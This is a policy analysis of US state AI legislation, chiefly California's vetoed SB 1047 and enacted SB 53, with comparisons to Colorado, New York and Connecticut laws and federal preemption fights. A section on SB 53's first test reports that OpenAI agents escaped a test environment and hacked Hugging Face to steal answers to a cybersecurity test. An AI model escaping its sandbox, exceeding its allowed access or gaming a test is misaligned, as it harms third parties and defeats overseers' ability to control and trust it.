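In 2024 and again in 2025, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, tried to put rules for frontier models into statute, which is harder to undo than an executive order. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, and signed the second, SB 53. In California, outside organisations called sponsors formally propose a bill and campaign for it, and two of SB 1047's three sponsors also sponsored SB 53. Because the two bills had the same author and much the same coalition but opposite results, they are a better test of what a coalition contributes than most of the evidence from Brussels or Washington.

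### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also set a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill, SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a large AI model, to write a safety protocol, secure the model against attackers and build in a way to shut it down completely. Before releasing the model, they would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and make reasonable efforts to prevent that. The bill would have banned the release of models that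 posed an unreasonable risk. It would also have required developers to hire independent auditors and created a state Board of Frontier Models to set the auditing standards. Owners of large computing clusters would have had to check whether their customers meant to train a model large enough to be covered by the bill.

If a model caused deaths, injuries or property damage, the state attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For the cheapest models the bill covered, the maximum fines would have been about $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages and court orders, which probably worried companies more than the fines did.

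The rest of the bill protected whistleblowers and started planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers who can't afford the machines the largest companies use.

### Who backed SB 1047, and who stayed out

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a safety organisation, sponsored SB 1047 with Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns for guaranteed income and against concentrated corporate power. Encode Justice has campaigned on both ethics and safety issues. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020 to fight a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores, a typical cause for the ethics community. By 2024 the group was also campaigning on catastrophic risk.

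The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Service Employees International Union, the National Organization for Women and Fund Her, which helps women run for office, also supported SB 1047. More than 120 actors, directors and other Hollywood figures signed a letter asking Newsom to approve it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known computer scientists worried about losing control of AI, endorsed it too.

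Ethics researchers are much harder to find among the supporters. AI Now, DAIR and Data & Society had no visible part in the campaign. Mozilla and Hugging Face, whose staff had helped to lead the April 2023 statement on the EU's AI Act, joined the open-source research group EleutherAI in warning Wiener about the effect on developers who publish their models for anyone to use. Fei-Fei Li, a co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argued in Fortune that the bill would hurt academic research and small companies, and objected that it did nothing about bias or deepfakes. (Li had also founded a start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that opposed the bill.)

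Li was right that SB 1047 did not address bias. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties and comparable disasters, so a company could have released a model that discriminated systematically without breaching the bill's safety rules. Apart from the whistleblower and CalCompute provisions, the bill offered little to ethics organisations, and researchers who rely on openly published models thought it could harm them.

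Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic criticised an early version, but after Wiener softened the text, it told Newsom in August 2024 that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Eight of California's representatives in Congress also intervened, which was unusual for a state bill (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The state Senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. In August the Assembly passed the amended version 48 to 16, and the Senate approved it 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

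### The governor's objections

In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted any regulation to be based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing.

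Newsom's complaint about high-risk settings resembles the ethics community's focus on how people use a system, but it probably didn't decide the veto. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of computing power as SB 1047, reserves its main duties for the richest companies and doesn't address high-risk uses. If his objections to these features had been decisive, he would have had to veto SB 53 as well. Wiener's second bill met only the demand for evidence, by building on a report that Newsom had commissioned.

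### A report between the two bills

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to propose a policy for frontier models. Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. One co-author was Deborah Raji, a specialist in auditing algorithms who had signed the critical communiqué after the Bletchley summit. The governor's process thus gave ethics researchers a role they had not had in the campaign for SB 1047.

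The report mainly argues that AI companies know more about the dangers of their models than anyone else, and that the public needs to see that information. Bommasani and colleagues compared the situation to that of the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking causes cancer and concealed it. They wanted developers to disclose the risks they find and what they do about them, and they favoured independent evaluation. They also proposed requiring developers to report serious incidents and allowing users to report them. They suggested that whistleblower protection might cover good-faith reports of danger as well as reports of illegal acts, since a company can take a serious risk without breaking any law.

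This approach came to be called "trust but verify": companies design their own safeguards and publish them, and public bodies check the companies' claims.

Wiener already had a bill under way. In July 2025 its official subject was still "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers", according to the same Assembly committee's earlier analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025). CalCompute and whistleblower protections were two parts of SB 1047 that had attracted relatively little opposition, and the Senate had passed the new bill by 37 votes to none. On 9 July, according to Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he added transparency rules for the largest companies and credited the governor's working group for them. These rules made SB 53 well known, but the Senate had voted before they were added, so its unanimous vote is weak evidence of support for them.

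### What SB 53 requires

The law is about "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
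- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic facts about the model on release. If the company also has annual revenue above $500 million, it must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it tests for catastrophic risk, decides whether to release a model, protects the model's weights and uses outside evaluators. It must summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. It must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

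SB 53 sets no standard that a framework has to meet, so a company could write a weak one and comply with it. But the law makes a company's voluntary promises enforceable, with a penalty of up to $1 million each time it violates its published framework. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which makes it harder to drop a promise quietly.

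Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the emergency-services office within 15 days, and must alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

SB 53's whistleblower clause protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports of a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk, or of a breach of the law's disclosure rules. Whistleblower protection could have served both safety and ethics advocates, but this clause does not cover discrimination. An employee who discovers that a model discriminates has to rely on California's general labour law, which protects people who report illegal conduct.

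CalCompute is the part of the law closest to the ethics community's concerns, in particular its concern about a few companies controlling the technology. The law provides for a 14-member consortium to plan a publicly owned cluster, if possible within the University of California:

| Seats | Members | Who appoints them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Universities and national laboratories | Secretary of Government Operations |
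| 4 | Technology and AI experts | Secretary of Government Operations |
| 3 | Labour organisations | Speaker of the Assembly |
| 3 | Ethicists, consumer advocates and other public-interest groups | Senate Rules Committee |

Labour and public-interest representatives would therefore hold six of the 14 seats. They would help decide who could use the cluster, how the state would run it and how much it would cost.

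SB 53 is more a package deal than an incompletely theorized agreement, because its sponsors put different measures into one bill. In Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), the group's director, Teri Olle, welcomed the transparency rules but gave more space to CalCompute, which she called a "public option for computing power". A package is easier to put together than an agreement on a single clause, because each partner only has to tolerate the others' demands, but it is also easier to take apart.

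### Was it a cross-community coalition?

Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53 with the Secure AI Project, a safety organisation that replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor. The Assembly committee's September analysis lists more than 50 other supporters. They include safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and wider allies such as the California Federation of Labor Unions, the Service Employees International Union, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction.

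The list includes few AI ethics groups. The nearest candidates are the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which promotes AI rules based on human rights; Oakland Privacy, which campaigns against surveillance; and TechEquity Action, which works on technology's effects on workers and tenants. AI Now, DAIR, Data & Society, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Center for Democracy and Technology are not on it. The coalition behind SB 53 is better described as an alliance between safety groups and wider allies, with an economic-justice organisation as an equal partner, although a generous reading would make it a cross-community coalition with a small ethics wing.

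### What the sponsors gave up

In July 2025 the Assembly committee strengthened the bill, adding annual independent audits from 2030 in line with the working group's advice. On 5 September, Wiener accepted amendments that removed the audits and much else. The committee's staff wrote that the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns, and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

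| | SB 1047 | SB 53 after the July amendments | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Independent audits | Required | Required yearly from 2030 | Not required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Developer says whether it has one | No rule |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million |
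| Who can change the scope | Board of Frontier Models | Attorney general | Legislature, after advice from the Department of Technology |

All three versions also set the minimum of 10^26 operations.

The amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower clause, so it does not protect outside red-teamers. They also narrowed the clause from employees generally, as in the July version, to employees responsible for managing risk. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) describes these as late changes that weakened the safeguards critics had wanted. The amendments also dropped the requirement that companies publish risk assessments for models they use internally, and took away cities' and counties' power to regulate frontier models.

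The final law, however, broadened the definition of a catastrophe by lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries in the July bill to more than 50.

A $1 million penalty is small for a company with billions in revenue, and the harm to its reputation from a public violation would probably matter more. The loss of the audits was more serious, because without them outsiders mostly have to take a company's word about whether it follows its framework.

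### Why the second bill became law

The breadth of the coalition can't explain why SB 53 became law and SB 1047 didn't, since the coalition was at least as broad in 2024. Unions, women's groups, film stars and some of the most cited computer scientists in the world supported SB 1047, and Newsom still vetoed it.

The biggest change was in what the bill required of companies. SB 1047 would have banned some releases and exposed companies to damages, while SB 53 mostly requires them to document and disclose what they do. In its letter of support, Anthropic praised SB 53 for using disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". It said the requirements would formalise what it and other leading developers were already doing, and would stop rivals from cutting back their safety work to compete. A rule that companies already mostly follow is much easier to pass than one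 that might stop a product launch.

Newsom also had a stake in the bill because he had commissioned the report on which Wiener based the new transparency rules. A veto would have meant rejecting his own experts' advice. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (Governor of California, 2025) presents the law as a response to that report and quotes a statement from Li, Cuéllar and Chayes. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, welcomed its successor. Wiener thanked the administration for "working with us to refine the legislation", which suggests that the governor's staff helped to shape the text. The announcement does not mention the bill's sponsors.

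Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 probably helped, because it let legislators say that a frontier developer could accept the bill. But the company had moved only from lukewarm approval of SB 1047 in 2024 to warm approval of SB 53 in 2025, so its support alone is unlikely to have changed the outcome.

Industry opposition also weakened, mainly because the bill had become weaker. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed it, but the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for the changes he had made and said they would drop their opposition if he made more. They objected that the bill's main rules applied only to large companies, although the Chinese firm DeepSeek had shown that a smaller company could build a powerful model. They quoted the working group, which had advised against thresholds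 based on company size. Newsom could easily have used this objection to veto SB 53, since he had given a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047. Instead, he signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after that veto. The Assembly had passed it 45 to 7, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for the final Senate vote.

The coalition deserves credit for keeping a bill moving through the legislature while the working group wrote its report, which let Wiener turn the recommendations into law within four months of their publication. Its members also kept CalCompute in the bill, the clause easiest to trace to a particular sponsor. But they had little power over the terms. The audits, which safety groups had wanted since SB 1047, were dropped under pressure from business groups, and the sponsors accepted the weaker bill rather than risk another veto.

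### The first test

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York, through its RAISE Act, and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The paper defends SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws, but says that California still needs better outside evaluation and fuller reports of serious incidents. Its co-authors are hardly neutral, since Scott Singer was a lead writer of the working group's report and Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, so their criticisms of the law carry more weight.

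In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. According to Mission Local, about 700 agents joined the attack, essentially to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had set them. Safety advocates had been warning about something very close to this. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators.

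The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. LawAI, a legal research group, concludes that the attack clearly falls outside three of them, which require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. LawAI doubts that the attack met all those conditions.

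The July 2025 version of the bill would have given the state a much better case. It covered loss of control that damaged property, as well as deception that subverted a developer's controls, even if the deception did not increase catastrophic risk. Wiener's September amendments removed property damage and limited the deception provision to cases that increased catastrophic risk. Less than a year later, these changes probably determined whether the most important AI incident of the law's first year had to be reported, though they had looked like minor drafting concessions compared with the loss of the audits.

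OpenAI opposed SB 53 but now wants it strengthened (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In November, the state attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that poor safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026). Bonta's office enforces SB 53 but can also sue companies under many other laws, so the lawsuit alone is not evidence that SB 53 works.

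It is hard to know how many other incidents companies have reported, because their reports are exempt from California's public-records law and the emergency-services office's first anonymised summary is not due until 1 January 2027. The attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports is due the same day.

### Bringing back what was dropped

The attack made some of the abandoned provisions popular again. On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, asking officials to consider placing independent verifiers inside AI laboratories, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and widening the definition of a reportable incident. He had just signed SB 813, which creates a system for certifying independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

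His administration went further in November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists proposals for mandatory safety standards, independent testing at every stage of a model's development and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its successors. The expert advisers included Alondra Nelson, who had led the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and Rob Reich, a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. As with the working group, the governor's office brought people from the two communities together, and the sponsors' coalition played little part.

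On 7 December Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that had proposed the audits, introduced a bill to rewrite much of SB 53. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that it would lower the threshold for a catastrophe from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one and require companies to report loss-of-control incidents. The Secure AI Project supports the bill. Andrew Doris, one of the group's policy directors, said SB 53 may have made Californians "somewhat safer, but certainly not safe". Newsom still maintains that vetoing SB 1047 was right at the time.

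SB 53 was still in force in December 2026, with its main duties intact. It has not yet been through a change of governor, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised quick action on AI safety, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). In California, the pressure is to strengthen the law. The main threat to it is a draft federal bill that would, for three years, override state rules on developing AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

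### CalCompute without a budget

CalCompute has done worse than the rest of SB 53. The law would create the consortium only once the legislature funded it. The project dropped out of the state budget in a May 2026 review, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). An independent group that had been working with the Government Operations Agency then formed its own consortium with the agency's approval. It includes researchers from seven California universities and is preparing the report the law requires by 1 January 2027.

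The volunteers may well write a good report. Their director, Daniel Romo, wants to "reintroduce some democracy into this technology", which is close to what Economic Security California Action intended. But the statute guaranteed seats for unions, ethicists and consumer advocates, with legislators making the appointments. A group that chooses its own members can invite the same kinds of people, but it probably has no duty to.

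The transparency rules cost the state little because companies do most of the work. A computing cluster needs public money every year, so legislators could stop it without repealing anything or voting against it. When this happened, safety groups lost none of their top priorities, much as the October 2024 coalition for the US institute had little reason to defend work on bias.

In November the Government Operations Agency recommended building CalCompute after all, partly so that independent researchers could use it to test advanced models. StateScoop reports that a surcharge on the fees developers pay to independent verification organisations would fund it. CalCompute's income would then depend on how much developers spend on outside verification, and in September 2025 the legislature dropped its plan to make them pay for yearly audits.

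## Three state laws for comparison: Colorado, New York and Connecticut

Comparing California with states that passed AI laws without a coalition makes it easier to judge whether the one behind SB 53 made a difference. The evidence only partly supports the assumption that each state law's supporters matched its subject, which would mean that civil-rights and consumer advocates backed Colorado's law on discrimination, safety groups backed New York's law on catastrophic risk, and both backed Connecticut's law, which covers a mixture of topics.

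### Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination

The Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) made Colorado the first state with a comprehensive AI law, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The act applied to "high-risk" systems, which make, or are a substantial factor in, important decisions about matters such as a person's job, housing, health care or insurance. Developers of these systems and organisations using them had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination".

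The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists what counted as reasonable care. A developer had to give its customers the documents they needed to assess the system, publish a summary of how it managed the risk of discrimination, and report newly discovered risks to the attorney general within 90 days. An employer or hospital using the system had to run a risk-management programme, complete an impact assessment and review the system every year. It also had to tell people when the system helped to decide their case, let them correct wrong data, and let them appeal, to a person if that was technically feasible. The law presumed that a company that did all this had taken reasonable care, unless someone proved otherwise.

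Insurers and banks could comply by following equivalent rules for their own industries. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so a rejected job applicant could not sue under it.

### Supporters who arrived late

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the Colorado Senate, started the effort. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that he had agreed on common wording with legislators in Connecticut, who were working on a very similar bill, in the hope of starting a national standard.

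Few organisations supported the bill while legislators debated it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024) records one witness in favour at the House hearing on 4 May. The Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's federation of unions, testified against the bill, as did the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce and a speaker for the Alphabet Workers Union, which organises Google's staff. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Colorado asked for amendments. Consumer Reports is the only client listed as supporting the bill in the lobbying register, which is reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No AI safety organisation appears in the register.

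Unlike the businesses, the unions thought the bill was too weak. According to the public interest coalition's *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, a later slide presentation, the original text let companies withhold anything they considered "confidential or proprietary", which labour and consumer groups would not accept. The final text exempted only trade secrets and made companies say when they used the exemption. This is one of the few clauses in the three states' laws that an outsider can trace to particular advocates, although the account comes from those advocates. The register shows that the AFL-CIO, the Teamsters and a teachers' union dropped their formal opposition between 4 and 8 May, as the bill went through the House.

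Advocates supported the act after it passed. Consumer Reports and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) jointly welcomed it. Kjersten Forseth, who had testified against the bill for the AFL-CIO, supported it in a press release from one of its House sponsors (Manny for Colorado, *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law*). In December 2024 the ACLU of Colorado, three unions, CDT, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and seven other groups signed a joint letter in favour of careful regulation (Consumer Federation of America, 2024). Again, no safety group took part. Civil-rights and consumer advocates were therefore the law's main defenders, though not the main reason it passed.

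The coalition also asked in its slides for a stronger law, with a right to sue and an outright ban on discriminatory systems, since existing civil-rights law prohibits discrimination no matter how careful the offender was. It warned legislators against narrowing the definition of a covered system. New York City had required disclosure only from employers whose software dominated the hiring decision, which let employers decide for themselves whether the rule applied to them. Researchers found that companies had almost totally ignored the rule.

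### From a duty of care to a duty to disclose

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 although the US Chamber of Commerce had asked him to veto it, as the lobbying firm BGR Group (2024) noted. He criticised it immediately. A task force then debated changes in public, but its members remained divided. *CR joins allies in explaining what to know about Colorado’s AI law* describes a briefing against attempts to weaken the act, which Consumer Reports wrote with the AFL-CIO, the ACLU, CDT and Towards Justice, a workers'-rights group. Three attempts to rewrite the act failed in 2025. Legislators agreed only to postpone it, from February to 30 June 2026.

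Polis meanwhile convened a second working group, as the Colorado Chamber of Commerce had recommended. This one met mostly in private, and in March 2026 all its members, including unions, consumer groups and business associations, approved a draft replacement, according to The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026).

In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 act. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, the company argued that building an AI model is expression protected by the First Amendment, and that the state was forcing it to redesign its systems to fit official views. The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) calls this the first federal move to invalidate a state AI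 law under President Trump's December 2025 executive order. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, then agreed not to enforce the act, or any replacement, until he finished writing rules. A magistrate judge approved the pause without deciding whether the act was constitutional.

Rodriguez introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. It passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the original was due to start. The new law drops the impact assessments and the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Organisations must still tell people when software helps to make an important decision about them, explain an unfavourable result and let them correct their data. Developers must document a system's intended uses and known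 risks. If a system discriminates, the state's ordinary anti-discrimination law applies, and the developer and the organisation using the system share liability according to their fault. Until 2030, companies get 60 days to fix an alleged violation.

Nobody opposed the bill at its first hearing. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists the ACLU, a disability-rights coalition, the hospital association and the Colorado Technology Association in support. Consumer Reports, Towards Justice and several union representatives asked for amendments. So did Data & Society, from the ethics community, which wanted developers and users to audit their systems every year and report the results. The advocates who had united against changes in 2025 therefore split over the 2026 compromise, with some accepting it and others asking for more.

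Rodriguez was unhappy with his own bill, which he said had "no testing, no requirements". In Kiowa County Press' *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026), he blames technology companies' spending and the Trump administration's different approach to AI. Both surely mattered, but the 2024 act also had opponents other than technology companies. Hospitals and educators found the new framework more workable, and business leaders were upset that the software company Palantir had left the state because of the old one.

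The argument is now about the rules for the new law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. In October, the US Chamber of Commerce asked for the duties to start at least twelve months after the final rules appear (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). EPIC and two consumer and children's groups asked for stronger rules. The original act never applied, so it fails the test for a durable policy.

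### New York's RAISE Act

Two Democratic legislators, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 used the same thresholds for computing power and training cost as California's SB 1047. It required developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

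It is plausible that safety advocates backed this law. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed it, and Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts its focus on catastrophic risk with the bias and discrimination that most state AI laws address. But there is less evidence about its other supporters than in Colorado or California, where official records name them, so it is hard to say whether any ethics organisations worked for it.

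New York's governor can agree to sign a bill if legislators agree to amend it soon afterwards. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul hard, according to the New York Law Journal (2025), and she used this power to demand what Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes as a complete rewrite. Negotiations reached a stalemate before legislative leaders strengthened her proposal. She signed the act in December 2025, objecting in a memo that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and signed the promised amendments on 27 March 2026.

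The amendments largely replaced New York's text with California's. The heaviest duties now apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The amendments also removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. But Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the core transparency requirements are largely intact, and big developers still have to publish and follow a safety framework.

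The resulting act seems to go further than SB 53, though the New York Law Journal concluded that it does not in substance. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The act also creates an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's power to make and enforce rules as broad. California needs a new bill to close the gaps that OpenAI's escaped agents exposed, while New York's regulator may be able to close some gaps itself. A less interested regulator could also do very little with that power.

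The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet.

### Connecticut's SB 5

Connecticut's legislators spent years trying to pass a comprehensive law against AI discrimination. The 2024 bill, which shared its wording with Colorado's, passed the state Senate without Governor Ned Lamont's support. The 2025 version, SB 2, also passed the Senate but failed after Lamont, who feared it would hamper innovation, threatened a veto. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* explains that the 2026 bill replaced the single framework for high-risk AI with a set of narrower duties.

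| Subject | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Chatbots | No erotic chatbots for users under 18; companies must monitor for signs of suicidal thoughts |
| Hiring and other employment decisions | Disclosure to the people affected, for systems deployed from October 2027 |
| Layoffs | Employers must say in official layoff notices whether AI was involved |
| AI-generated content | Rules on content provenance (information about where content came from) |
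| Frontier models | Protection for whistleblowers |

Connecticut's law looks like a combination of the safety and ethics agendas, but it gives each community only a little. On frontier models, Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026) mentions only the whistleblower protection and nothing like the published safety frameworks in California and New York. On employment, Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) point out that employers do not have to assess the risks of their software and that the law avoids the term "algorithmic discrimination".

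Most of the rest of the bill concerns children and workers, the usual priorities of the wider allies. Lamont praised the bill for "protecting children, ensuring workers are being treated fairly" and promoting innovation, according to MLex's *Connecticut Gov. Lamont signs AI legislation with chatbot, employment provisions* (2026).

There is no good evidence that safety and ethics groups campaigned for SB 5 together. Both agendas can end up in one document without a coalition, as with President Biden's executive order. Both communities could easily have supported whistleblower protection without working together on it.

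Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill at a hearing in March and on 7 May asked Lamont to veto it, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment". He signed it later that month. The bill no longer contained the general duties he had objected to, and it had passed by 32 to 4 in the Senate and 131 to 17 in the House, margins wide enough to override a veto. The rule on layoff notices took effect on 1 October 2026, and other provisions start on various dates up to January 2028.

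### Comparing the results

| | Colorado AI Act | RAISE Act | SB 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known advocates | Few before passage; civil-rights, consumer and labour groups afterwards | Prominent safety researchers | No known joint campaign |
| What it lost | Duty to prevent discrimination; impact assessments | Release ban; higher penalties; wider coverage | Earlier bills' general duties on high-risk AI |
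| When it lost it | After signature, before taking effect | As a condition of signature | Before passage |
| Main opposition | Businesses, the governor, xAI, the Justice Department | Technology companies, the governor | Technology companies; the governor in earlier years |
| Position in December 2026 | Repealed; replacement starts January 2027 | Starts January 2027 | Partly in force |

Governors in all three states forced legislators to narrow their plans. Connecticut's law seems to have survived best, but the table suggests this is because Lamont forced the changes before it passed. Comparing only the signed laws with what remains of them therefore underestimates how much Connecticut's advocates gave up.

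Colorado's act also imposed much heavier duties on far more organisations. Schools, hospitals and ordinary employers would have had to assess their software, whereas the RAISE Act's main duties fall on a few very rich developers. Those companies already have to publish safety frameworks in California, so similar rules in a second state add little to their work. The EU's rules for high-risk uses and for general-purpose models differed in the same way. Even if a few safety groups had signed the December 2024 letter, they would probably not have saved Colorado's act from so many opponents.

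Timing matters too. Polis signed the Colorado act when Biden was president and no other state had a comparable law, so Colorado became the obvious target once the federal government turned against such laws. Connecticut's legislators could see what was happening in Colorado and draft their own law to avoid the same trouble.

The cases are also not independent. Colorado's act and Connecticut's failed 2024 bill had much the same text, and New York's final law is mostly California's with a regulator added. This makes it especially hard to measure what SB 53's sponsors achieved. New York obtained similar transparency rules without a comparable coalition on record, but this doesn't show that California's coalition was unnecessary, because Hochul had California's text to copy and that text's sponsors had spent two years helping to get it passed.

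The clearest difference between the two laws is that California's includes CalCompute, a public computing cluster that an economic-justice group championed, while New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent. This is some evidence that a broader group of sponsors can widen a bill's contents, but New York also had less need for a cluster because it had been funding Empire AI, a cluster for researchers, since 2024.

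## The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration and its allies in Congress tried several times to preempt state AI laws. The targets included Colorado's rules on discrimination and California's rules on frontier models, so safety and ethics groups had the same reason to object, as did unions, consumer groups and child-safety campaigners. By early December 2026 none of these attempts had produced a statute. These groups have found it much harder to agree on what Congress should pass instead than to oppose preemption.

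### The ten-year ban

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill by a single vote. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law written specifically for AI for ten years. Republicans put it in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes out of 100. Senate rules require each clause in such a bill to affect federal money, so Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, changed the ban to apply only to states that wanted broadband grants. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) opposed this version as a threat to public trust.

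Many others were already campaigning against the ban. MacKenzie, in *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had co-led the 2024 campaign for the US AI Safety Institute, helped organise one coalition of over 130 advocacy groups and another of 260 state legislators. ARI also gathered more than 25,000 petitions from voters and arranged press appearances by Republican state lawmakers in the final week. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress, and the ACLU reports that 17 Republican governors joined the opposition. These opponents didn't have to agree on what a good AI law would contain, because the ban would have blocked whichever state laws each of them cared about.

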